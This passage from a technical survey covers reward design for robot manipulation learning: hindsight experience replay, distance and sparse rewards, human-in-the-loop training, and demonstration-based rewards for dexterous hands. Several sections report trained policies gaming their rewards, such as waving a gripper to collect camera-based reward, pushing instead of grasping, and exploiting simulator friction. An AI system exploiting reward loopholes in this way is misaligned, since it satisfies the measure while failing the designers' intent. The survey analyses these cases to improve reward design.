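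In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training with this reward raised success from 19% to 82% over three runs, which ended with no decoy stacks. In the drawer task, also over three runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on the simulator's own measure. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help.

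An obvious alternative is to withhold the reward whenever an unnamed object moves. Luo and colleagues tried this in the drawer task with a limit of 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly every successful attempt. After one training run with this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, as the robot mostly stopped achieving anything. A looser limit might have kept more of the successes, but it would have rewarded attempts that opened the wrong drawer slightly.

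Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it works on a real robot only for policies trained in simulation. It also keeps the named object in the state the robot left it in, so it doesn't prevent exploits like the flipped brick. The experiments covered two tasks, and only the drawer task was tested on a real robot.

### Four kinds of gap

The cases fall into four kinds, which call for different repairs.

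| Kind | Cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measured quantity | Flipped brick; box carried by the table | Measure the relation between objects that the task is about |
| Missing gate | Thrown pancake; cube struck with the scoop | Pay for height or time in the air only with contact, or near the target |
| Fooled observer | Hand in front of the ball; wrong drawer or cube | Change what the judge or reward model sees |
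| Simulator flaw | Disabled gripper forced open, with some doubt | Correct the physics or the model of the robot |

Some placements are arguable. The moving table also belongs in the last row if the designers meant it to be fixed. The forced gripper belongs there only if real fingers would have stayed shut. Policies that exploit unrealistic friction in simulated hands are clearer examples for that row.

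A trick that depends on errors in the simulator's physics should stop working when the policy moves to a real robot, which at least exposes it. The other gaps can persist on real hardware, as when the real arm kept opening the wrong drawer.

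## Sparse rewards with goal relabelling against distance rewards, from 2017

Some of the loopholes described above came from reward terms added to get learning started. A sparse reward avoids those terms, but the robot then needs another way to learn from failed attempts. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight experience replay (HER), which stores a failed attempt as a success for the goal it actually reached. They also reported that simple distance rewards failed on every task that HER solved with a sparse reward.

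### How goal relabelling works

HER suits tasks in which the goal changes between episodes, such as moving a box to a given point. The policy takes both the state and the goal as input. The reward is 0 if the box is within a set tolerance of the goal after a step, and −1 otherwise.

The method needs an off-policy learner, one that can learn from actions chosen by an earlier version of the policy. Such a learner keeps a replay buffer, a store of past steps that each record the state, action, reward, next state and goal. After every episode, HER does the following:

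1. It stores each step with the original goal.
2. It picks a goal that the episode did reach, such as the box's final position.
3. It recalculates the reward of each step for that goal and stores a second copy.
4. It trains the networks on random samples from the buffer.

Suppose the goal is 30 cm to the right of the box, the tolerance is 5 cm, and the arm pushes the box only 12 cm before time runs out.

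| Step | Box position after the step | Reward for the goal at 30 cm | Reward for the goal at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step has the same reward, so the learner can't tell a useful push from a useless one. The relabelled copy shows which actions move a box 12 cm to the right. This evidence is valid because the same actions would have moved the box the same way whatever the goal. Since the goal is an input to the network, some of what it learns about moving the box 12 cm can carry over to moving it 30 cm. As the policy improves, its failed attempts end further from the start, so the relabelled goals become harder.

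If the arm misses the box, the relabelled goal is the box's starting position and every step in the copy gets a reward of 0. That copy contains no information about pushing, so HER still depends on the arm moving the box by chance. Random motion often pushes a box but rarely lifts one, which is probably why pick-and-place needed the easier starts or goals mentioned earlier.

*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies the idea to a rule-based learner and describes relabelling as turning a sparse reward problem into a dense one. This is a little loose, because the reward in each relabelled copy is still a yes-or-no test, although many more of the stored episodes contain a success.

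### Pushing, sliding and lifting with a sparse reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a puzzle in which the learner flips one bit per step to turn a random string of bits into a target string. A standard learner solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, which have about 8,000 possible states. Adding HER let it solve strings of 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ states.

They then trained a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a parallel-jaw gripper, on three tasks. In pushing, the arm moved a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hit a puck towards a target beyond its reach. In pick-and-place, it carried a box to a point 10 to 45 cm up. They used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the return from those actions.

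DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states helped a little with sliding but not with the other two. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, on average over five training runs. The test was fairly generous, though. A push or a lift counted as a success if the 5 cm wide box ended within 7 cm of the goal, and the limit for sliding was 20 cm.

The choice of substitute goals mattered for sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues got near-perfect results when they relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the puck reached later in the same episode, but not when they used only its final position. With more than eight, results got worse because too little of the buffer had the original goals. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal, but learning was faster with varied goals.

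The pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials on a real Fetch arm. It had trained on exact box positions, but the real robot estimated them from a camera. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, the policy succeeded in all five new trials. These ten trials show that the transfer is possible but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

### The distance rewards that failed

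Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with

r = λ · dᵖ − d′ᵖ,

where d is the object's distance from the goal before the action, d′ is its distance afterwards, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0 the robot loses reward at every step for the distance that remains. With λ = 1 it gains reward for reducing the distance and loses reward for increasing it. The table gives the four rewards for a box 20 cm from the goal and a push that moves it 5 cm.

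| λ | p | Reward | Push towards the goal | Push away from it | Average of the two | Box left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −d′ | −15 | −25 | −20 | −20 |
| 0 | 2 | −d′² | −225 | −625 | −425 | −400 |
| 1 | 1 | d − d′ | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | d² − d′² | 175 | −225 | −25 | 0 |

Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards, though −d′² performed best. Rescaling the rewards, clipping large distances and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object did not make training succeed either.

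The four rewards are less varied than they look. If we rearrange the discounted sum for λ = 1 as in the potential-based shaping example, we get

return with λ = 1 = dᵖ at the start + (1 − γ) · (return with λ = 0).

The starting distance does not depend on the policy, so over a long horizon both values of λ rank all policies in the same order. The test therefore covered two objectives, distance and squared distance, each in two forms that may differ in how easy they are to learn. All four forms replaced the sparse reward, whereas potential-based shaping adds a term to it.

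None of the rewards had a contact bonus, a stage indicator or a gate. The negative result does not extend to dense rewards in general, because Popov and colleagues had stacked bricks that same year with a staged reward and a variant of DDPG. Andrychowicz and colleagues themselves noted that successful manipulation without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards than theirs, and argued that designing one could take as much knowledge as programming the behaviour directly.

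### Why a distance reward might fail

One explanation they gave is that training reduces the distance, while success only requires the object to end up close enough to the goal. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the goal, just outside the 7 cm limit, and another puts it exactly on the goal half the time and 20 cm away the other half.

| Policy | Average distance | Average squared distance | Success rate |
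|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 64 | 0% |
| Bold | 10 | 200 | 50% |

Both distance rewards favour the cautious policy, which never succeeds. A policy that always reaches the goal would beat both the cautious policy and its alternative on every measure, so these rewards can mislead an imperfect learner but don't make failure the best outcome. This probably matters most for sliding, where the arm cannot correct a bad hit.

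Their other explanation is that the penalty for moving the box the wrong way discourages exploration. An untrained policy pushes in roughly random directions. Under squared distance, an equal mix of good and bad pushes earns an average of 25 less than leaving the box alone, and pushing raises the expected reward only if more than 56% of the pushes go the right way. Under plain distance, the same mix breaks even in the table, but a sideways push also moves the box from 20 to about 20.6 cm from the goal, so random pushing loses reward there too. The policy may learn to avoid the box before it learns to steer it, and Andrychowicz and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments. With a sparse reward, a bad push doesn't reduce the reward, because the robot would get −1 anyway.

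This second account fits the behaviour they saw, but it doesn't explain why squared distance, which penalises random pushing more than plain distance does, gave the best results of the four. Relabelling should also have reduced the problem, since most pushes count as progress towards wherever the box ended up. Andrychowicz and colleagues offered both explanations as possibilities and did not test them separately.

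### The 2018 comparison

OpenAI's *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, which has several of the same authors, soon weakened the negative result. It compared sparse and dense rewards, with and without HER, on four Fetch tasks and on tasks for a simulated Shadow hand. The 24-joint hand had to bring its fingertips to given positions or turn a block, an egg or a pen. Each combination had five training runs.

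| Learner | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Learns with difficulty or not at all | Usually learns more easily with the arm, but often fails with the hand |
| DDPG with HER | Best results overall | Also learns, but less well |

The exception was moving the arm's gripper to a point, which every combination learned. Even the best combination did not fully solve the pen tasks.

In the newer runs, DDPG with HER could learn from dense rewards, although it did better with sparse ones. Without HER, dense rewards usually worked better. The report does not establish why the 2017 runs had failed. Among other changes, the newer runs collected experience from more parallel simulations and put some of the pick-and-place goals on the table.

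*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* suggests two reasons why sparse rewards work better with HER. One is that the critic has less to learn. With a dense reward for the hand, it has to predict a sum of future distances and rotation errors, while with a sparse one it only has to tell successful states from failed ones. (Strictly, it also has to predict how soon success will come, because every step before it costs 1.)

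The other suggested reason is that a dense reward favours strategies that head straight for the goal. A hand may need to improve its grip before it turns an object, and the rotation error does not fall while it does so. For example, a block might start 1.5 radians from its target in a 100-step episode. Turning it at once reduces the error to 0.8 before the fingers run out of reach, for a total penalty of about 80. Spending 20 steps on a better grip and then turning the block all the way gives a total penalty of about 30. The dense reward ranks the second strategy higher, but the learner must go through 20 steps with no improvement in reward to discover this.

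### Local optima and a self-balancing distance reward

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tried to keep the distance reward while removing its local optima, which are behaviours that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would do better. In a U-shaped maze, for example, an agent can get stuck against the wall nearest the goal because every route to the goal first takes it further away. A robot arm faces the same problem when it has to lift a ring off a peg before carrying it sideways.

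Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start with the same goal. Each attempt treats the point where the other one ended as a place to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's end point).

Suppose one attempt ends 4 m from the goal, the other ends 7 m from it, and the two end points are 6 m apart. The closer attempt earns min(0, −4 + 6) = 0 and the other earns −7 + 6 = −1. If both attempts end at the same spot 4 m from the goal, each earns −4, so attempts that end in the same dead end earn less than attempts that spread out. To avoid reinforcing the dead end, the learner also ignores the closer attempt unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. Once one attempt reaches the goal, a failed attempt is about as far from that end point as from the goal,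 so the two distances cancel and it earns about 0, as it would under a sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues compared the methods on two mazes, with five training runs each. They used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from attempts by the current policy, for both the plain distance reward and Sibling Rivalry.

| Method | Runs that found the goal, point in a maze | Runs that found the goal, simulated four-legged robot in a maze |
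|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| HER with a sparse reward | 1 | 3 |
| Curiosity bonus with a sparse reward | 1 | 2 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |

HER had trouble here because the places the agent reached by accident were poor practice for goals on the far side of a wall. HER learned quickly on a different task, in which the agent switched the squares of a grid on and off to match a picture. The plain distance reward failed again there, because a random switch usually makes the picture worse, so the agent soon stopped switching squares. In a Minecraft building task, the agent trained with the distance reward learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block. These results support the idea that penalties discourage exploration, and they extend it to a different learning algorithm.

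None of the experiments used a robot arm. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, Sibling Rivalry worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for ignoring the closer attempt. It also requires control over each episode's start and goal, which is easy to set up in a simulator but slower on a real table.

### What a shaped reward costs

*Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020) compared a sparse reward with a hand-built one on a task closer to those in the previous sections. A simulated Sawyer arm had to lift a block using camera images and joint and force sensors. The sparse reward was 1 when the touch sensor was active and the gripper was at least 15 cm above the basket that held the block. With this reward alone, the arm never learned to lift the block.

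They instead trained additional policies to produce simple changes in the sensor readings, such as moving the block's colour to the left or right in the camera image. Each episode ran three policies in turn, and all added to a shared store of experience. The lifting policy learned from this store but received only the sparse reward. It reached its final performance after about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 simulated arms.

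Learning was faster with a shaped reward for reaching and grasping, but Hertweck and colleagues point out that such a reward takes effort to design and requires knowing where the block is. On a real robot, that means calibrating cameras, detecting the object and estimating its pose. Their own method still needed a rough choice of colours to track. On a real arm, it took about 9,000 episodes, or six days, to learn to lift reliably.

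The additional rewards could also be exploited. When they rewarded a change in one direction without penalising the reverse, the arm waved its gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block to collect reward repeatedly. When too much of the background was the same colour as the block, the arm covered parts of the picture instead of touching the block. In this design, such tricks waste training time but can't earn the lifting policy any reward.

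### Binary rewards on real robots

Robots can learn much faster from a sparse reward when a person helps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, a system that trains directly on real arms. An operator first steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes, and the recorded images are used to train a classifier to recognise a completed task. The policy receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over during training whenever the robot gets stuck.

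Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and the longest, fitting a timing belt, took six. The trained policies succeeded in every trial, with 10 trials for a chained shelf assembly and 100 for each of the other tasks. Policies that imitated the operator, mostly trained on as many demonstrations and corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. The table gives success rates for three tasks with different amounts of human help.

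| Human help | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows the usual result of a sparse reward with nothing to guide exploration. In the other rows, people supplied the guidance that a dense reward would otherwise provide. Luo and colleagues chose this approach because they consider reward shaping task-specific, slow to design and sometimes infeasible. They did not train HIL-SERL with a shaped reward for comparison, so the results show that shaping was unnecessary here but not that it would have done worse.

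Tasks that involved grasping also had a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing, so their reward was not entirely sparse. In several other tasks, including the memory card and the shelf panels, the robot held the part from the start. The robot might also exploit errors in the classifier, which was usually more than 95% accurate on test images. The operators collected extra examples where it made mistakes.

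The approach was still in use in 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations per task, adds human corrections during training, and uses HIL-SERL as one of its baselines. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes such methods for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task without dividing it into stages. Training for multi-fingered hands uses demonstrations in a [related way](#).

### Dense rewards in simulation, and pushcut

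A simulator doesn't need the instrumentation that Hertweck and colleagues described. Large simulated training runs still use hand-built dense rewards. For example, Shukla and colleagues used them in 2026 to train a robot hand to catch thrown objects. For robot policies that work from camera images, some designers now have another model produce the dense reward. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that derives the reward from a learned value estimate and others that reward estimated progress.

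Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, instead rewarded only the outcome. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An attempt earned 1 if the simulator registered the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm compares several attempts from the same starting state, so it learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail.

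The result therefore depends heavily on how good the model is before reinforcement learning begins. Li and colleagues tested this on five simulated two-arm tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

On the task of picking up two bottles, the model trained on 100 demonstrations improved from a 1.2% success rate to 4.3%, while the one trained on 1,000 improved from 29.7% to 68.3%. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure is about 9% at a 1.2% success rate and about 94% at 29.7%. The weaker model therefore rarely gets anything to learn from, even though the sparse reward is the same.

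The outcome reward also did not specify how the robot should do the task. In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot, and every demonstration showed it grasping, carrying and placing the can. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can across the table instead. It also pushed the object in another task that required placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", for "push-driven shortcut", and say the model discovered a more efficient strategy. They point out that grasping and pushing earn the same reward if both succeed. They show pictures of the behaviour but do not report how often it occurred.

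Whether pushing the can counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If only the can's final position matters, pushing is a good solution, and a dense reward with a grasping stage might have kept the robot from finding it. If the can is open and full, or the robot will later have to lift it over an obstacle, the success condition is incomplete. The designer could then require the can to leave the table on the way, but would again have to test whether the robot is really gripping a raised object.

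## Unnatural hand motions and correction with human demonstrations, from 2017

In the pushing example, the reward for the outcome did not specify how the arm should move the can. With a multi-fingered hand, even a dense reward with several stages leaves much more of the motion unspecified. The human-like Adroit hand has 24 joints: two in the wrist, five each in the thumb and little finger, and four in each of the other fingers. If a reward is based on the distances from the palm to the object and from the object to the target, all finger movements that produce the same distances earn the same return.

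Even a reward for the exact position of all five fingertips would not fully determine the hand's motion. With the wrist still, it would fix 15 coordinates, but the fingers have 22 joints, so seven degrees of freedom would remain. The reward would not distinguish between the remaining motions, so training tends to keep whichever it finds first. A penalty on effort or speed favours small or slow movements, which may not look human.

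Some of these motions work only in the simulator. Suppose two fingertips pinch a 200 g object (about 2 N) from opposite sides, each pressing with 1.5 N. With a friction coefficient of 1, friction can support up to 3 N, so the grip holds. With a coefficient of 0.3, friction can support only 0.9 N, and the object falls. A reward for height alone, as in the Lego task, does not favour a grip with fingers under the object, which depends much less on friction.

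### Four tasks for the Adroit hand

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated Adroit hand on four tasks:

- Relocation: pick up an object and carry it to a target.
- Door: undo a latch and open the door.
- Hammer: pick up a hammer and hit a nail with it.
- Pen: turn a pen in the hand to a target orientation.

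With a sparse reward, random exploration led to success only in the pen task. The team then wrote a shaped reward for each task, a process they describe as laborious, and put the formulas on the project's website. With these rewards, the natural policy gradient algorithm reached high success rates on all four tasks. DDPG failed even after considerable tuning.

The successful policies moved erratically, in ways no person would. The relocation policy also performed poorly when the object's size or mass changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute both problems to the reward. They argue that people have a robust idea of how to pick something up but find it hard to express it as a formula.

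### Demonstrations as a starting point

They therefore collected 25 demonstrations per task. For three of the tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset controlled the simulated hand. Training began with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's actions likely in the states the demonstrator visited. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, for example, the hand often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail.

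Reinforcement learning then continued from the cloned policy, using the demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG). Each update follows the direction

g = Σ_own ∇ ln π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ_demo ∇ ln π(a|s) · w,

w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A.

The first sum covers the policy's own recent attempts. π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state, so this sum makes better-than-average actions more likely. The second sum covers the demonstrations and makes the demonstrator's actions more likely.

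The weight w scales with the largest advantage in the current batch, so the demonstrations keep their influence regardless of the size of the rewards. It also shrinks as the number of updates k grows, because λ₁ is below 1. With λ₁ = 0.95, the factor λ₁ᵏ falls to 60% after 10 updates and to 0.6% after 100. By then training depends almost entirely on the task reward. The demonstrations influence which of many good policies training finds, without changing which policies are best for that reward.

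The table gives the training time in hours of simulated robot experience.

| Task | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Sparse reward with DAPG | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 98 | 5.8 | 17 times |
| Hammer | 50 | 6.1 | 8 times |
| Door | 16.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 times |
| Pen | 96 | 3.3 | 29 times |

Rajeswaran and colleagues report a speed-up of almost 30 times for relocation, but in their results table only the pen task comes close to that. The pen demonstrations came from a policy trained for many iterations on a shaped reward, not from people, because the lack of touch in virtual reality made the task hard to demonstrate. The 3.3 hours for the pen task do not include the time spent training that policy.

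DAPG also produced smoother, more human-like motion and a relocation policy that was much more robust to changes in the object. Training on a range of object sizes and masses made DAPG's policy even more robust. Shaped rewards without demonstrations did not produce such a policy in a comparable time.

The DAPG runs used demonstrations and a sparse reward, while the others used a shaped reward and no demonstrations, so dropping the shaped reward may also have contributed to the smoother motion. The team judged the motion from video and said its quality was hard to quantify. They tested robustness on one task and ran all experiments in simulation.

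### The same method on real hands

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained directly on two real hands, a three-fingered claw that cost under $2,500 to build and a four-fingered Allegro hand that cost about $15,000. The claw learned to turn a valve by 180°, flip a box on a spindle and, mounted on an arm, open a door. For the valve and the box, the reward was

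r = −|Δθ| + 10 · 1[|Δθ| < 0.1] + 50 · 1[|Δθ| < 0.05],

where Δθ is the remaining angle, apparently in radians. It says nothing about the fingers. The printed door reward, −(θ_door − θ_closed)² − (x_arm − x_door), would penalise opening the door, so it presumably contains a misprint.

The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving the claw's fingers by hand. They measured the time until a policy succeeded in 10 out of 10 test attempts.

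| Task | Hours without demonstrations | Hours with DAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Box | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Door | 15.6 | Not reported |

Both columns appear to use the same reward, so this comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations better than the 2017 comparison. The speed-up is about 2.5 times for the valve and 2.7 times for the box, even though Zhu and colleagues call their demonstrations slow and suboptimal. They also describe the resulting motions as gentler and easier for a person to interpret, again based on video.

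The valve policy trained with demonstrations was more robust to new starting angles but less robust to random noise in its observations and actions. In a separate simulated test, a penalty on speed made movement smoother but slowed learning because it discouraged exploration. On the real claw, training without that penalty still produced safe behaviour.

### Demonstrations as the reward

*DexMV* (2021) replaced the sensor glove with video. A camera system records people handling objects, and software translates their movements into demonstrations for a multi-fingered hand in a simulator. Imitation-learning algorithms performed much better with these demonstrations, including on new objects.

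Later systems put the recorded motion into the reward itself. They first retarget it, which means finding the robot joint angles that best match the human hand in each frame. The robot then earns reward at every step for keeping its hands and the object close to where they were in the recording. The designer needs no separate stages for reaching, grasping and lifting, because the recording contains them in order. A hand that stalls beside the object soon falls behind. (Some designers of grasping rewards use a single reference grasp pose in a similar way.)

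*ManipTrans* (2025) is an example for two hands. According to *DONIC* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it reuses a general network that imitates hand motion and trains a correction on top of it for each task. *DexDuet* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that *ManipTrans* also relaxes the simulator's physics early in training to make the object easier to control.

They also argue that such methods rely too heavily on the object's path. A robot can move a bottle exactly as the person did while holding it with the other hand or letting its fingers slide. The reward therefore still doesn't fully determine how the hand moves, even though it now includes a complete human example.

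### Matching human contacts

Zhang and colleagues keep the usual tracking rewards and add two terms that compare each robot hand with the human hand, relative to the object. The first is

r_graph = exp(−5 · direction error − 20 · gap error).

The direction error compares the way the palm and fingers point. The gap error compares the distances between fingertips, after scaling the human hand to the robot's size. If all directions match and the gaps differ by 2 cm on average, this term is exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

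The second term compares contacts. It divides each hand into the palm, thumb and other fingers, and finds each region's distance from every part of the object and the closest point on that part. Its error is

e = |min(d_robot, 5 cm) − min(d_human, 5 cm)| + 1[d_human < 5 cm] · ‖p_robot − p_human‖,

where d is the distance and p the closest point. The reward for the region is exp(−50 · max(0, e − 0.01)), with e in metres.

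| Human finger | Robot finger | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the object | Touches it 0.5 cm from the same point | 0.5 cm | 1 |
| Touches the object | Hovers 3 cm above the same point | 3 cm | 0.37 |
| Touches the object | Touches it 4 cm from that point | 4 cm | 0.22 |
| Stays more than 5 cm away | Touches the object | 5 cm | 0.14 |

A plain contact bonus would give the full reward for the first, third and fourth rows. This term also guides the finger before it makes contact. The total gives the most weight to regions where either hand is within 1 cm of the object, and no weight to those where both are more than 5 cm away.

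Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier contact terms for comparing individual frames without checking whether a contact stays in place. Their own terms also compare individual frames, but the human's contact point doesn't move during a firm hold, so a robot finger that slides more than 1 cm away from it loses reward.

To measure contacts separately from the object's path, they find periods in which the human hand holds a part without slipping. The robot scores higher the less its contact points drift on that part during those periods, and a hand that does not touch the part scores zero. The table shows the results of removing the new terms, over seven demonstrations with three training runs each.

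| Reward | Object-tracking score | Contact score |
|---|---|---|
| Both new terms | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Without the direction and gap term | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Without the contact term | 86.4 | 65.4 |
| Without either | 76.7 | 49.0 |

Removing one term worsens tracking only slightly but greatly reduces contact, which supports the claim that tracking can be good even when the grip is wrong. With neither term, six of the 21 runs failed, so the contact guidance also helps the robot learn to move the object at all.

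The team also compared their method with DexMachina, an earlier tracking method, by pairing runs that followed the object about equally well. Their run had the higher contact score in 117 of 122 pairs. Eleven raters then judged which run handled the object more like the human in 24 pairs that tracked equally well. They picked the run with the higher contact score in 251 of 264 judgments. The scores in these pairs all differed by at least 10 points, so the study shows that people notice large differences but does not test small ones.

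Human-like contacts did not guarantee a secure grip. After the recording ended, the team froze the targets and checked whether the object stayed within 5 cm of its final position for three seconds. The object stayed within that range in 32% of attempts with their method and 16% with DexMachina.

### Multiplied object terms and contact gates

The systems above train a policy for each recording. Sun and colleagues trained one policy to follow 1,845 recordings with two hands. Their object reward multiplies three factors:

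r_object = exp(−9 · position error) · exp(−2 · rotation error) · exp(−14 · velocity error).

Suppose the recorded object passes through a point at 0.3 m/s while the robot leaves its own object lying there. Position and rotation match, but the velocity factor is exp(−4.2) ≈ 0.015, so the product is also 0.015. An average of the three factors would give a reward of 0.67 even though the robot did nothing. The drawback of multiplying is that when the object is 30 cm out of place, the position factor is about 0.07, so even correcting its rotation perfectly adds almost nothing to the reward.

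The full reward is therefore a sum:

r = 1.5 · (0.25 · r_hand + 0.45 · r_object + 0.15 · r_contact + 0.15 · r_hold).

The hand term compares the robot's hands with the retargeted motion. The contact term rewards each fingertip for being close to the object and for touching it, while the hold term rewards only touching. A gate limits both terms to fingertips that touch the object in the recording at that moment. A hand that should have let go therefore gets no reward for holding on, and it does not lower the other hand's reward. Unlike the contact term of Zhang and colleagues, these terms do not depend on where on the object a finger lands, which allows useful sliding and rolling.

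The touch test requires a force above 0.5 N on the fingertip and a distance of less than 3 cm between the fingertip and the object. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the force may come from something other than the object. A fingertip 2.5 cm from the object that presses against another finger would receive the full hold reward and about 74% of the contact reward.

Without the gate, success fell from 86.8% to 81.1% on new recordings of familiar objects, and from 57.3% to 48.8% on new objects. These differences are three of 53 recordings and 14 of 164, and each condition had only one trained policy, so the evidence for the gate is modest.

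The success test is also lenient about the object. It averages the object's position error with the wrist's and accepts up to 10 cm, so an object 16 cm out of place passes if the wrist is 4 cm out. On the familiar objects, the average object error was about 10 cm and 53°. The fingers stay close to the human example largely because the policy can shift each finger joint's target by at most 0.15 radians (about 9°) from the retargeted motion. The low finger errors are therefore weak evidence of what the reward taught the policy.

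### Catching instead of demonstrating

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), by a team at ByteDance, explains unnatural grasps differently. The team argues that policies trained to pick objects off a table exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator and learn precarious two-finger pinches that fail on a real hand. The team changed the training scene and used no demonstrations.

In their simulator, the hand waits with its palm up while objects of random size, shape, mass and friction fall into it. Gravity brings the object to the hand, so the reward needs no reaching stage. The policy has to close the fingers around each object, which the team says favours grips that surround the object and centre it in the palm. The policy also has fewer chances to learn tricks before the grasp, such as tipping or dragging the object. It does not learn to approach an object on a table, so that would need another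 controller.

Once a finger touches the object, the reward pays for matching a commanded grip strength. For each finger except the thumb, it includes

exp(−(F − F_target)² / 2σ²),

where F is the contact force and σ sets the tolerance, and a similar term for joint torque. The thumb only has to keep its force and torque within a permitted range.

The reward also encodes some human preferences. One penalty grows with the variance of the base joints of the four fingers, which makes them bend together as human fingers tend to. Another pulls the outer finger joints towards a central position. The team presents the first as a way to avoid unnatural postures, so the result cannot be attributed to catching alone. Their grasping experiment compares the force and torque terms, but it does not compare catching with tabletop training, or training with and without the finger penalties.

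The trained policy ran on a real 12-joint hand without further training and grasped irregular objects it had not encountered before, but the team reports no grasping success rate. In tests, grip force and joint torque rose roughly in line with the command.

Simulated friction and an underdetermined reward probably both contribute to unnatural motions. If friction were the whole cause, policies trained on real hands should move naturally without demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues trained on real hands and still found that demonstrations made the motions gentler. But when they trained the valve task in simulation, varying the friction and motor-control settings was crucial for transfer to the real claw. Demonstrations help to choose among motions that work, while realistic or varied physics removes some that succeed only in simulation.

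### How each study judged naturalness

"Natural" had a different meaning in almost every study.

| Study | How it judged the motion | Test on real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | The researchers watched video | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | The researchers watched video | Trained and tested on real hands |
| Zhang and colleagues | Drift of contact points, and eleven raters | Replayed recorded motions on two robot systems |
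| Sun and colleagues | Distance from the retargeted human motion | None with measured results |
| *Closing the Reality Gap* | The team's description of the grasps | Ran the policy on a real hand |

Some of the hardware tests are also weaker evidence than others. Zhang and colleagues replayed joint movements from the simulator on real robots, which did not react to the object. This shows that real hands can perform the motions, but the robots cannot recover if the object slips. *DexCast* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of methods that recover hand and object motion from video, which researchers test only in simulation or by this kind of replay.

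### What the difference between hands costs

A human demonstration also has to fit a robot hand with different proportions and often fewer fingers. After retargeting, the robot's fingers may stop short of the object or pass into it, so the robot can lose the object immediately when an episode starts in the middle of a recording. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a simulated force that pulls the object along its recorded path. They reduce this force separately for each segment of the recording as the policy improves, and the final policy runs without it. When they used the same level of force for the whole recording, the contact score fell by 6.3 points and training took 20% more updates.

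Sun and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by replaying each retargeted motion without a policy and discarding those in which the hands immediately lost the object or threw it away. Their training set therefore excludes some of the recordings least suited to the robot hand.

For hands with fewer than five fingers, Zhang and colleagues drop the unmatched human fingers from both new reward terms. Their results for four robot hands on the same demonstrations give some indication of how much this reduces performance.

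| Robot hand | Fingers | Object-tracking score | Contact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire | 5 | 88.7 | 79.6 |
| XHand | 5 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Schunk | 5 | 94.1 | 80.4 |
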